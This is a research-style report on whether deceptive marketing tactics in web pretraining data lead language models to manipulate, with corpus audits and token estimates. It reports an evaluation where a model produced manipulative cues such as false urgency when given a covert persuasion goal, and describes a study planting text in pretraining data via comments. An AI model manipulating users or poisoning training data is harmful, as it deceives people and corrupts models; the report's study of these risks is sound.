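# Does dark-pattern marketing text in pretraining data teach language models to manipulate?

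## What are dark patterns, and what would it mean for a model to learn them?

A dark pattern is a design or a piece of wording that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make, to the benefit of whoever uses it. Common examples from online shops include a countdown timer for a sale that doesn't end when the timer runs out, a warning that only three pairs of shoes are left when many more are in stock, and a notice that someone nearby has just bought the same pair. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn mostly from huge collections of web pages, many of which are written to sell something. The models may plausibly learn these sales tactics too, but that hypothesis involves several separate claims, and evidence for one can be very weak evidence for another.

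### The term and its taxonomy

Harry Brignull, a user-experience designer, proposed the term "dark patterns" in a blog post, *Dark Patterns* (2010). Designers already used "antipattern" for designs that are bad through laziness or error, and Brignull wanted a term for designs made carefully, with a good grasp of psychology, to trick users. His first examples included budget airlines that add insurance to the basket unasked, and mailing systems that make people log in with a long-forgotten password before they can unsubscribe. He left out outright scams, which he thought clumsy and easy to identify, and focused on what above-board companies do. A filter that removes fraud and spam from a collection of web pages could therefore well leave most dark patterns in place.

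Brignull now prefers the term "deceptive pattern". With lawyers he uses "deceptive or manipulative pattern" because, as he explains in *A primer on design industry terminology*, the first chapter of his book *Deceptive Patterns*, some of these designs deceive nobody. More importantly, Gray, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge*, apply the term "dark pattern" to design choices that subvert, impair or distort a user's ability to choose freely and with the relevant information, "regardless of the designer's intent". Brignull's original wording required somebody to be doing the tricking, but under this newer definition a page can contain a dark pattern even if nobody meant any harm. The newer definition suits text written by a language model because a researcher can judge the page without first settling what, if anything, the model intends.

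Gray and colleagues started from ten existing taxonomies, half of them from regulators. They ended up with 262 named patterns, many of them the same thing under different names, and merged these into 65 on three levels. A high-level pattern is a general strategy. A meso-level pattern is an angle of attack within that strategy, and a low-level pattern is the concrete device on the screen, which software may be able to detect. There are five strategies:

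- Sneaking hides, disguises or delays information that would change the user's mind, such as a fee that appears only at checkout.
- Obstruction makes a task harder than it needs to be. An account that takes a minute to open and a week to close is the standard case.
- Interface interference gives some options more prominence than others, for instance by preselecting the expensive one.
- Forced action demands something extra before the user can carry on, such as registering an account.
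- Social engineering exploits people's cognitive biases and their wish to follow social norms.

The first four mostly need buttons, menus and a checkout. Social engineering loses the least when reduced to plain text, which is what language models mainly train on. Its meso-level patterns include urgency (pressure from a deadline), scarcity (pressure from limited supply) and social proof (pressure from what other people are said to do or think). A countdown timer is a low-level pattern under urgency. The catalogue keeps growing, and other researchers have drawn up separate lists for chatbots.

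Researchers classify some of these patterns differently. Gray and colleagues put low-stock messages under social proof, because they reason that shoppers take low stock as a sign of demand, and they put "activity messages" (someone just bought this) under urgency. Brignull's book puts low-stock messages under scarcity and activity messages under social proof, as does the 2019 survey of shopping sites by Mathur and colleagues. Two studies that each report a rate of "urgency" may therefore have counted different kinds of sentences. The rest of this report uses "urgency", "scarcity" and "social proof" in Brignull's sense, which is more intuitive.

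### The same sentence, honest or not

Each of the three tactics fits in one line of shop text, and whether that line is deceptive depends on facts outside it.

| Tactic | Shop text | Honest if | Deceptive if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | "Sale ends at midnight tonight." | the price goes up at midnight | the same sale starts again in the morning |
| Scarcity | "Only 3 left in stock." | the warehouse holds three | a plug-in picked the number at random |
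| Social proof | "Maria in Leeds bought this 4 minutes ago." | Maria did | software made up the buyer, the town and the time |

The right-hand column describes real products. In Chapter 15 of *Deceptive Patterns*, Brignull examines Hurrify, an add-on for Shopify stores whose countdown timer restarted by default when it reached zero. The same chapter describes a vacuum cleaner on Samsung's website with a "limited time only" discount that ran through November and December 2022. Another add-on, in Chapter 18, offered to generate a stock count between 3 and 5. A third, in Chapter 17, let shopkeepers choose the towns of imaginary buyers and gave each purchase a random time from the past twelve hours. Brignull doesn't object to such messages when they are true, since seats on a flight do run out and a shopper may well want to know what is popular.

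Official definitions disagree about whether a true claim can be a dark pattern. The OECD's *Dark commercial patterns* lists false urgency and misleading social proof, so it doesn't cover a true deadline. The Queensland Government's *Identifying dark patterns in your business practices* likewise treats activity notices as a possible problem when the activity is fake, or when the purchases are real but spread over a long period. But in *Types of dark patterns*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), urgency covers any limit on a deal that puts pressure on the buyer, "real or fake". Gray and colleagues define the low-level patterns under urgency, scarcity and social proof as requiring some falsehood or distortion, except that a limited-time message only has to lack a specific deadline.

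Whether a marketing line is honest or deceptive can depend on facts the text does not contain, such as how many items are in a warehouse or which options are in a settings menu. If a language model's training data includes "Only 3 left in stock" from both an honest shop and a dishonest one, the model receives the same words twice and cannot learn from those words alone which shop was lying. A researcher who searches the data for such phrases has the same problem. They can find language that pressures customers, but they need information from outside the page to establish that it is deceptive.

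The case is clearer when the model writes the text itself. If it drafts a page for a shop without access to stock figures, any stock figure it includes is invented, and will be true only by luck if the page goes live unchanged. Sometimes the number is surely a placeholder for the developer to replace, but a shopper looking at the finished page cannot tell whether it is one.

### Persuasion and manipulation

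A shop that tells people its kettle boils in ninety seconds is trying to influence them, and few would object, so the useful distinction is between kinds of persuasion. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed et al., 2024) makes this distinction for AI systems. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasoning and other trustworthy evidence, while manipulation takes advantage of cognitive biases or misrepresents information. Manipulative persuasion is therefore influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, rather than by giving them true and relevant reasons. A shop that lies about how many items are left in stock is misrepresenting information, but an accurate count is a relevant fact. A true deadline under a flashing red clock is harder to classify, because it informs readers but also hurries them into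 acting before they have thought about it.

Philosophers have no agreed theory that would settle such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most existing accounts into three rough families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. A timer that resets is manipulative on the trickery account. A flashing clock with a real deadline is manipulative, if at all, on the pressure account. One influential view in the bypassing family equates manipulation with hidden influence. The fake timer fits that definition only partly, because people can see the clock but not that it restarts.

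Philosophers disagree about how much advertising manipulates. Robert Arrington argued in 1982 that it very seldom does. Michael Phillips concluded in 1997 that some advertising does manipulate, but that critics vastly overestimate its power. So text with a lot of marketing in it may not contain much manipulation.

Researchers have to measure manipulation indirectly, by looking for cues that a reader can spot. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses eight, including false urgency or scarcity and social conformity pressure. The study also shows why capability (what a model can do when asked) needs to be separated from propensity (what it tends to do unasked). In one part, Google's Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of public policy issues in conversations with people. When it was told to use manipulative cues, 30.3%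 of its responses contained at least one, according to a language model judge. When it was given only its covert goal and told not to deceive or invent misinformation, the figure was 8.8%.

These rates are weak evidence about deadlines and stock warnings, because the most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and the maligning of other people. The model also had a side to argue for even in the condition with the 8.8% rate, so the manipulation there was not entirely unasked. A request with no hidden goal would be a stricter test of propensity.

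### How a language model learns to write like a shop

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training. The model reads a text up to some point and predicts the next token, meaning the next word or part of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token which really came next becomes more probable. Over a text of *T* tokens, the quantity that training pushes down is

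$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where *p* is the probability the model gave to token $x_t$ after seeing all the tokens before it. The sum is small when the model gave a high probability to every token that occurred. It contains no term for whether the text was true, and none for whether the customer regretted the purchase.

Developers call the result a base model. Given the first half of a page, it writes a plausible second half. The essay *llms roleplay characters* illustrates this with a moisturiser review that breaks off mid-sentence, just as the reviewer is about to describe how her skin feels six weeks into a new routine. Finishing it convincingly requires some idea of who wrote it. The author is probably a woman with dry skin who reads skincare forums, but could also be a copywriter who has never used the product. A good predictor has to allow for both, since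 both kinds of people write such reviews.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that to predict text by and about many people, a model has to represent their goals, beliefs and dispositions, much as a novelist does. In its example, a base model completes a passage in which a man gives a former colleague a lukewarm reference because he wants the job himself. Predicting that text requires an understanding of self-interest and disloyalty, but the model doesn't have to be disloyal itself.

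Post-training is all the training after pretraining, and it turns the base model into an assistant. Developers set up conversations between a user and an assistant and adjust the model towards the replies they prefer. They use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on example prompts paired with desired responses, and reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Marks and colleagues describe the effect as selecting and refining one character, the Assistant, from the many that the base model can simulate. They are unsure how complete this account is. Anthropic, where they work, leaves open in its summary of the *persona selection model* whether post-training also gives models goals beyond producing plausible text.

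### Four claims in one

The idea that dark-pattern marketing teaches language models to manipulate breaks down into four claims, each of which can be true or false.

1. Presence: text that uses these tactics is in the corpus, in more than trace amounts, after developers have filtered the web pages they collected.
2. Capability: the model can reproduce the tactics when someone asks for them.
3. Propensity: the model uses them when nobody has asked.
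4. Cause: pretraining on that text is the reason it does.

A model trained to predict the next token in dark-pattern text will probably become able to write it. If a corpus holds thousands of product pages that say "Only 3 left in stock", training penalizes the model for giving "stock" a low probability after "Only 3 left in", and so raises that probability. Training also pushes the model to learn larger regularities, such as the kind of praise that fills a testimonial.

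A model can learn to produce dark patterns without training on shop pages, because the web also holds plenty of text about dark patterns, including Brignull's catalogue and regulators' guidance, complete with worked examples. In *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2025) suspected that models might reproduce deceptive designs from their training data, and named as sources both web pages and online knowledge about the tactics and the psychology behind them. We can therefore infer very little about where a model learned to write a fake countdown from the fact that it writes a flawless one on request.

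A model that can write dark patterns does not necessarily tend to use them, because what it learns depends on context. Training rewards the model for predicting "stock" after "Only 3 left in" on a product page, but it rewards different continuations in a physics textbook or a page of medical advice. A model can learn how a genre is written without pursuing that genre's aims in everything else it writes, and post-training then pushes its replies towards a different genre, the helpful answer. Marks and colleagues point out that writing insecure code is compatible with helpfulness when a user has requested it, but is evidence of malice when nobody has. Likewise, a fake deadline written on request is poor evidence of what the model does on its own.

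However, the characters a base model can simulate must include many salespeople, and post-training may not have made them much less likely to appear when the subject is selling. A request for a product page that "sells more" makes a false deadline likely, and if the model writes one, that counts as propensity, since nobody asked for it. The propensity is modest, though, because the model is following the conventions of a genre. This is weak evidence that it would press a false deadline on the person it is talking to, so results about web pages and results about conversation need separate treatment.

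The hardest claim to establish is that dark-pattern text in pretraining data causes a model to manipulate. A model might manipulate without being asked because its instructions set a sales target, or because post-training rewarded whatever got results. It might also infer from general knowledge of people that deadlines hurry them, without needing examples from marketing. Comparing existing models does little to separate these explanations, since nearly all of them were trained on web text. A clean test would train two models that are identical except for the dark-pattern text in their pretraining data, give both the same post-training, and count how often each one manipulates without being asked. Nobody appears to have published that experiment, so for now the argument has to rest on evidence for the separate claims and on experiments with other kinds of training data.

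## How much of the text used for pretraining is marketing?

In open English corpora, pages that exist mainly to sell something make up roughly a tenth of the text after basic cleaning, and a few per cent after the stricter filters that some developers add. Pretraining corpora contain trillions of tokens, so even a few per cent is a lot of sales copy. These figures include both honest and deceptive marketing, and the audits that produced them use different definitions of marketing.

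### From a shop page to a corpus

Most open pretraining corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected more than 250 billion web pages over 18 years. When its crawler visits a shop's product page, it stores the HTML code that the server sends, without running any of the scripts inside. An extraction program then keeps what looks like the main text and removes menus, footers and other boilerplate. For HPLT v2, a multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive, Burchell and colleagues extracted 62 terabytes of text from 4.5 petabytes of crawl data, or about 1.4% (*An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, 2025).

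Developers then remove copies and apply simple rules. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) reports how many pages remained after each step for a corpus of 24 trillion tokens. Removing exact and near copies reduced 248.4 billion pages to 70.5 billion. Keeping only English left 34.8 billion, and rules about text quality left 23.6 billion, less than a tenth of the original number.

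The rules reject, for example, pages with fewer than 50 words and pages that keep repeating the same phrases. None of the rules concerns selling or honesty, so a page selling a kettle passes if it has three paragraphs of ordinary prose. At this stage, it is probably more likely to be removed as a near copy of another page, since many shops paste in the same description from the manufacturer.

### Why most adverts never arrive

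Advertising networks choose the adverts around a news article automatically when somebody opens the page. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, investigated whether an attacker could buy such adverts to plant text in training data. They found 1,056,481 advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl, and 92.9% of the slots were empty. Another 6.9% contained traces of advertising that they could not classify, and 0.15% were image banners with no text. They found no text adverts.

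The slots are empty because the page contains only a blank container and a script that starts an auction among advertisers when a browser runs it. Common Crawl doesn't run the script. Graf and colleagues also loaded 10,000 of the pages with a crawler that does run scripts. Most slots then filled, but 75.9% of them held a frame from another website, whose contents the browser keeps separate from the surrounding page. A further 5.6% contained text, which the researchers read and found to be only topic suggestions generated by Google and stray code, with nothing written by advertisers.

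The marketing that reaches a corpus is therefore mostly what the site's owner put on the page, such as the product description, the list of benefits and the testimonials. Some paid promotion gets in too. Graf and colleagues did not count sponsored articles, affiliate links or adverts that a publisher places by hand. All of these can be part of the page's own text, so an extraction program is unlikely to remove them.

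Marketing text can also enter a corpus through comment spam, even on pages that don't sell anything. Graf and colleagues detected comment systems on 3.4% of pages. When they replaced the comments in saved copies with their own text, extraction kept about 72% of the planted comments. Later filters left 5.5% of the affected pages.

Crawls that don't run scripts probably contain fewer dark patterns than shoppers see, because countdown timers and pop-ups about recent buyers often depend on scripts. These crawls still capture text typed directly into a product description, such as "Only 3 left, order today."

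### Product pages before and after filtering

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful breakdown by kind of page. Its tool, WebOrganizer, assigns each page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. A format describes a page's style and purpose, regardless of its subject. Examples include personal blogs, news articles and tutorials. Two of the formats are plainly commercial. "Product Page" covers descriptions and promotions of products and services, including products in a looser sense, such as university courses. "Spam / Ads" covers spam, pages stuffed with search keywords, short adverts for other pages or products, and pages with no apparent purpose.

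To reduce the computation needed to label pages, Wettig and colleagues trained a 140-million-parameter model to imitate Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a large open model from Meta. The large model chose each page's format from its text and web address. The 140-million-parameter model learned first from a million labels by a smaller Llama model, then from 80,000 by the large one. The large model was at least 75% confident on 79% of the test pages. On those pages, the 140-million-parameter model chose the same format 91.8% of the time, and 80.5% of the time for the format it handled worst.

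These figures measure agreement with another model rather than with people, and they leave out pages that were hard for the large model to classify. The classifier also assigns only one format to each page, so a blog post that ends by selling the reader a course will usually count as a blog post.

Wettig and colleagues applied the classifier to a corpus of 200 billion tokens, which they had made by filtering 1.64 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text with rules and removing duplicates. Product pages made up 11.5% of the corpus, the second-largest share after personal blogs (22.9%).

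They then tested two quality filters, which are rules or classifiers that decide which crawled text to keep. The FineWeb-Edu filter scores pages for educational value, imitating another Llama model's ratings. The DCLM filter scores pages by how closely they resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4. With each filter, they kept the highest-scoring pages until they had about 30 billion tokens. The table gives the share of each format that could contain marketing, with encyclopedia-style articles for comparison.

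| Format | Cleaned corpus | After FineWeb-Edu filter | After DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product page | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Spam / ads | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| User review | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Content listing (includes product catalogues) | 7.9% | 5.2% | 1.6% |
| Organisation's news (includes press releases) | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Organisation's "about" page | 1.7% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
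| Listicle ("top 10" articles) | 3.1% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Knowledge article | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |

Together, product pages and spam make up 13.7% of the cleaned corpus, 4.6% after the FineWeb-Edu filter and 4.2% after the DCLM filter. Adding the other five formats that may contain sales copy raises these totals to 31.7%, 16.8% and 11.0%. The larger totals are too high as estimates of marketing, since a content listing may be a site map and a press release may come from a university. They also omit any promotion that the classifier labeled as personal blogs.

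The FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters each kept about 15% of the whole corpus, but only about 5% and 4% of the product-page tokens, respectively. A large filtered corpus can still contain many product pages. DCLM-baseline, a public corpus made with the same DCLM filter, has 3.6 trillion tokens, and 2.8% of that would be about 100 billion tokens of product pages. The true number may be lower, because DCLM-baseline includes only the top tenth of documents.

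Neither filter was designed to address manipulation. A page that explains how kettles work will tend to score higher for educational value than one that advertises a sale, so the product pages that remain are probably more informative than the discarded ones. But they aren't necessarily more honest, because a false stock count in a well-written description would hardly change the score. The DCLM filter also kept a good share of user reviews, which matter because fake reviews are a form of false social proof.

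Benchmark performance is another reason for developers to cut product pages. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 tiny models on different mixtures of formats and used the results to predict which mixture would do best on two standard tests, one of general knowledge and one of common sense. The predicted mixture contained 5.3% product pages and almost no spam.

### Counting by register and by line

Linguists sort texts by register, a kind of text defined by its situation and purpose, such as news, instructions or advertising. One register in the HPLT v2 dataset is "informational persuasion", which *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) describes as advertisements and commercial sites. The paper reports about 421 billion tokens of it in English. That is roughly 15% of the total for the nine main registers, about 2,850 billion tokens. When the researchers trained models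 on one register at a time, those trained on informational persuasion were among the weakest.

That percentage is rough because the registers overlap. The classifier can give a page no label, one label or several, and a blogger's account of a holiday that also promotes the hotel could reasonably get two. The sum includes such a page twice if it is counted under both registers, but misses some commercial text if pages with several labels are left out. The published counts don't show which is the case, and the subregister for descriptions of things and people has more tokens (781 billion) than the register it belongs to (695 billion).

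Burchell and colleagues count pages with several labels separately. In English, 10.8% of the dataset has informational persuasion as its only label, and 23.6% has more than one label. The share with a persuasion label is therefore between 10.8%, if none of the mixed pages has it, and 34.4%, if all of them do. Neither extreme is likely. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025), which describes the next version of the corpus, lists persuasion combined with narrative among the frequent label patterns, so at least some of the mixed pages are commercial.

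The labels contain errors. The register classifier averaged an F1 score of 77% across the five languages it was trained on. F1 combines the share of its labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds, and a perfect score is 100%.

A third audit found a much smaller share. Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025), in *FinerWeb-10BT*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to review 20,000 documents from FineWeb, a public English corpus that had already been through rule-based filtering. The model marked each line as clean or wrote a short label for what was wrong with it, and the researchers grouped these labels into eight categories of low-quality text. Of the 328,472 lines, 7,339 (2.23%) fell under "Promotional & Spam Content".

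Two people checked the model's labels on a sample of 726 lines. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), averaged 0.70 across all the categories and 0.73 for the simpler choice between clean and not clean. This is decent agreement, but they saw each label before accepting or correcting it, which may have raised the scores. The scores are also weak evidence about promotional lines in particular, because the sample would contain only about 16 of them at the overall rate.

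The 2.23% and 11.5% figures don't contradict each other, because the two audits measured different things. WebOrganizer classifies pages by their main purpose, so every sentence on a product page counts, including a kettle's capacity and the length of its cord. Henriksson and colleagues assessed whether each line was good training text, which they defined as continuous English written by a person and taken from the main content of a page. A fluent product description can meet that definition and count as clean. A line such as "Subscribe now and save 50%" at the foot of a news article adds to their count of promotional lines but not to WebOrganizer's total for product pages.

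Differences in filtering matter more for other comparisons. The 11.5% and 2.23% figures both describe text filtered by rules but not yet by a quality classifier. Myntti and colleagues used a version of HPLT v2 without its final cleaning, because cleaning might remove more of some registers than of others. The 4.1% and 2.8% figures for product pages describe the small part of the corpus that a quality classifier kept.

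### Audits from 2026

More recent audits suggest that text with a high quality score can still be marketing. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) released annotations of more than three billion documents from widely used corpora. A small language model rated each document on 18 properties, including "commercial bias", which has a five-step scale that runs up to pure marketing. The researchers examined 10,000 documents from each of the five quality tiers of Nemotron-CC, an English corpus sorted by an ensemble of quality classifiers. Documents in higher tiers were better written and more informative for their length on average, but even the "high" tier contained heavily commercial documents and pure marketing.

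A single quality score combines several things, so good writing can offset commercial bias in the score. The audit's main weakness is that Idahl and colleagues checked their annotator against Google's Gemini 3 Pro and not against people, so the two models could share mistakes about what counts as commercial.

They also compared six European languages in FineWeb-2, a multilingual corpus whose developers use one procedure for every language. Commercial bias was one of the two properties that varied most across languages. The English figures are therefore a poor estimate for other languages, and two single-language audits show how large the difference can be.

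*Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, 2026) describes a content farm, a network of sites filled with machine-generated pages, in the Slovak part of FineWeb-2. The farm supplied 1.4 million documents, or 5.32% of the total, and 12.3% of all the words because its pages are long. In the crawl where it was most common, its share reached 38.7%. The farm had passed the filters, and most of it would have passed stricter ones. Content farms aren't shops, and the study doesn't establish how much of the farm's text is marketing, but the case shows that a few prolific operators can distort an average taken over millions of sites.

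The Chinese figures are far more extreme. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of the vocabulary of 11 open Chinese corpora comes from adult sites, gambling, online games, video sites and meaningless fragments. The share ranged from 0.50% to 83.38%. In the Chinese part of Common Crawl, it rose from 35.35% in 2021 to 79.52% in 2026, with a dip in between.

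Zhang and colleagues counted only tokens with at least three Chinese characters, which leaves out most ordinary short words, so these percentages are not shares of all text. The pollution is also mostly adult content, with some gambling, and very little of it resembles an ordinary shop's marketing. Comparing the corpora is more informative. Those with careful source selection and filtering stayed below 1%, so a developer's choices can matter more than how polluted the web is.

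### What leading laboratories disclose

All of these figures come from public datasets, and the companies behind the most widely used models disclose much less. Hojel and colleagues write that even developers who publish their models' parameters rarely disclose what is in their training data, and that transparency is declining as datasets grow. No leading laboratory appears to publish a breakdown by page type like WebOrganizer's. Meta's paper on Llama 3 discloses more than most, but according to Wettig and colleagues it only briefly mentions using classifiers to reduce over-represented kinds of web data. Henriksson and colleagues find it vague about how an earlier Llama model judged the quality of web pages.

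The open corpora are still the best available guide to what laboratories train on, since laboratories all draw on much the same web and have similar reasons to filter it. A laboratory's mixture could contain less marketing than these corpora, because books, code and licensed material would reduce the share of shop pages, or more, if its own crawler runs scripts and collects the timers and pop-ups that Common Crawl misses.

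Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues planted a claim that one brand was better than a rival in each of 300 documents, for example that Citroën makes better cars than Renault. They then had GPT-4o mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia, and the claim remained in 65.3% of the documents. Rewriting shop pages this way would probably remove much of the sales language but keep many of the claims.

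## How much of that marketing uses urgency, scarcity or false social proof?

By volume, very little of it uses these tactics. Such wording makes up about 0.05% of a cleaned web corpus by a rough calculation, or 5 billion tokens in 10 trillion. In the corpus audits that come closest to measuring this, Wettig and colleagues counted product pages, Henriksson and colleagues counted promotional lines, and Idahl and colleagues rated documents for commercial bias, but none of them counted tactics such as deadlines or low-stock warnings. A direct count may exist elsewhere, but without one, the best place to start is research on the shops themselves.

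### A survey of 11,000 shops

The most detailed baseline is still a 2019 survey, *Dark Patterns at Scale*. Mathur, Acar and colleagues used a commercial classifier to find the shops in a list of 361,102 popular websites, and kept the 19,455 that were in English. Their crawler found product pages on 11,286 of these sites and took up to five from each, 53,180 in all.

A second crawler then selected a size or colour, added the product to the basket and went on towards the checkout, recording any text that appeared on the way, including pop-ups and timers. In a test on 100 pages, it reached the checkout 66 times.

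The crawler split the pages into about 13 million segments, which are small blocks of visible text such as a button label or a stock notice. The researchers replaced every number with a placeholder, so that "Only 3 left" and "Only 7 left" became the same text, then removed duplicates, which left about 1.3 million segments. An algorithm grouped these into 10,277 clusters by the words they contained. One researcher scanned the clusters and kept 1,768 for closer inspection. Two researchers examined 200 of those, using screenshots and visits to the sites for context, and agreed fairly well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.74). One researcher then examined the rest.

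"Dark Patterns at Scale" found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, or 11.1% of the sites it examined. The table lists the six types that fall under urgency, scarcity and social proof.

| Tactic | Type | Instances | Sites | Shown to be deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Countdown timer | 393 | 361 | 157 |
| Urgency | "Ends soon", with no deadline | 88 | 84 | no count |
| Scarcity | Low-stock message | 632 | 581 | 17 |
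| Scarcity | High-demand message | 47 | 43 | no count |
| Social proof | Activity message | 313 | 264 | 29 |
| Social proof | Testimonial of unclear origin | 12 | 12 | no count |

These six types account for 1,485 of the 1,818 instances, or 82%. Most of the others are "confirmshaming", where the button that declines an offer has a label such as "No thanks, I like paying full price".

The 11.1% includes sites that used only other dark patterns, such as confirmshaming. Scarcity messages appeared on 609 sites (5.4%), so the share of shops using at least one of the three tactics is between 5.4% and 11.1%, probably closer to 11.1%.

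Mathur and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound because they looked only at text on product, basket and checkout pages. The figure for a pretraining corpus could still be lower. The more popular shops in the survey were more likely to use dark patterns, and a corpus also includes many obscure shops. The survey's crawler also ran scripts and filled baskets, and Common Crawl's does neither.

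### Catching a false countdown

Mathur and colleagues counted every low-stock message in their survey as a dark pattern, whether or not it was true. To find the false ones, they sent their crawler back to the relevant sites every four hours for five days. They also joined the screenshots of each countdown timer into a video and watched it. They classed a timer as deceptive if it restarted with the same offer, or if the offer remained after it ran out. By this test, 157 of the 393 timers (40%) were deceptive.

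To check stock messages, the researchers set aside every site where the number stayed the same between visits and worked out how the others produced theirs. Sixteen shops lowered the count on a fixed schedule, and one picked a random number whenever the page loaded. For activity messages, they read the code of each page. Most of the 29 deceptive messages used random numbers, for example for how many people were "currently viewing" a product. The clothing site thredup.com added made-up names and places to a list of "just sold" products that never changed.

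The rates of about 3% for stock messages and 9% for activity messages are minimums. Mathur and colleagues could not check activity messages that a shop generated on its own server, and a shop that always showed "Only 3 left" would have passed their stock test. Altogether they showed that 203 of the 1,485 instances (14%) were deceptive. The true share is surely higher, but we can't tell from the survey how much higher.

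The same survey traced many activity messages to outside suppliers. It identified 22 suppliers, whose code was present on 1,066 of the shops. Two of them openly advertised the ability to fake orders, one on a web page titled "Fake it till you make it".

### Newer counts

European inspections since then suggest higher rates. The European Commission's *Consumer protection* (2023) reports that national authorities checked 399 online shops and found fake countdown timers on 42 of them (10.5%). Mathur and colleagues had found deceptive timers on only 140 of 11,286 sites (1.2%). The Commission's *EU check reveals misleading sales practices online* (2026) found that 18% of 314 traders used countdown timers, claims that a product was running out, or similar pressure. More than half of those cases were misleading, so at least about 9% of the traders misled people this way.

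Shops may have become worse between 2019 and 2026, but the numbers are poor evidence of a trend. The 2026 inspection took place during the Black Friday and Cyber Monday sales, when timers are probably most common. Authorities may also have picked shops they already suspected, and human inspectors can notice things that a crawler misses.

*50 Shades of Deceptive Patterns* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger number. Its detector, DPGuard, flagged deceptive patterns on 49% of 765 popular websites, but that figure is weak evidence of how common urgency and scarcity are. The patterns it flagged most often on websites were buttons of unequal prominence, hidden information and compulsory registration, and the researchers suspect that cookie notices are a major reason. DPGuard also groups timers and fake scarcity with confirmshaming, and its F1 score for that class on websites was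 only 0.59.

A reasonable estimate is that 5% to 18% of shops use at least one of the three tactics. The upper end of that range comes from the busiest sales of the year.

### From shops to tokens

Turning this into a share of a corpus takes three numbers. Product pages made up 11.5% of the tokens in Wettig and colleagues' cleaned corpus. Suppose that 11.1% of those tokens come from sites that use the tactics, as in the 2019 survey, and that a typical page on such a site has 500 words, of which 20 carry the tactic. An example with exactly 20 words would be "Hurry, only 3 left in stock! Sale ends at midnight tonight. 12 people have this kettle in their basket now." The share of the corpus is then

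$$0.115 \times 0.111 \times \frac{20}{500} \approx 0.0005$$

or about 0.05%, which is 5 billion tokens in a corpus of 10 trillion.

The first two numbers were measured, but on different collections of pages, and the third is a guess. The next table varies each number separately, then all three together.

| Assumption | Lower value | Tokens in 10 trillion | Higher value | Tokens in 10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
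| Product pages are 11.5% of tokens | 2.8% (after the DCLM quality filter) | 1.2 billion | 31.7% (every format that may contain sales copy) | 14 billion |
| 11.1% of those come from sites using the tactics | 5.4% (scarcity messages alone, 2019) | 2.5 billion | 18% (EU traders, 2026) | 8.3 billion |
| 20 words in 500 carry the tactic | 5 words | 1.3 billion | 50 words | 13 billion |
| All three | | 0.15 billion | | 57 billion |

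The highest figure is nearly 400 times the lowest, so 5 billion is only a rough guide. But even the highest is under 0.6% of the corpus.

The calculation also assumes that every product page on an affected site carries the tactic and that Common Crawl captures it. Neither assumption will hold everywhere, so the central figure may be too high. But the calculation also leaves out affiliate blogs, archived newsletters and long sales letters, some of which are full of deadlines.

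The guess of 20 words can be partly checked against the 2019 survey. *Dark patterns in e-commerce* (Yada, Feng and colleagues, 2022) removed duplicates and empty entries from the survey's 1,818 instances, leaving 1,178 different texts. That is about 0.09% of the survey's 1.3 million different segments, or one in 1,100. The calculation above implies that the tactics make up 0.44% of the words on product pages, about five times as much. Segments and words are different units, and many segments are menu items that an extraction program would discard, which would raise the 0.09%. Still, the comparison gives some reason to think that 5 billion is too high rather than too low.

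The amount of this text that is deceptive is even less certain. It would be about 0.7 billion tokens based on the 14% that Mathur and colleagues could prove, or over 2.5 billion based on the "more than half" from the 2026 inspection.

These shares are tiny, but they amount to a lot of text. At about four tokens for every three English words, 5 billion tokens would make nearly 200 million 20-word messages, which is plenty for a model to learn from.

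### What one copy of a page cannot show

Mathur and colleagues had to visit a page repeatedly to show that its timer was false. A corpus usually holds one copy of a page, and developers delete near copies, which tends to remove the evidence that a "last chance" sale never ended.

An auditor could find some evidence of false urgency in Common Crawl's older snapshots. If the same page says a sale "ends tonight" in both March and June, the claim is suspect, although the shop may have held two real sales. This method would work only for deadlines that the shop typed into the page, and it couldn't verify stock counts.

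Testimonials are somewhat easier to investigate. Mathur and colleagues searched Google for the exact wording of each one and found that two sites selling sports jerseys had the same testimonials under different customers' names. Researchers could search a corpus the same way, ideally before deduplication. But a testimonial that appears only once may still have been written by the shop owner.

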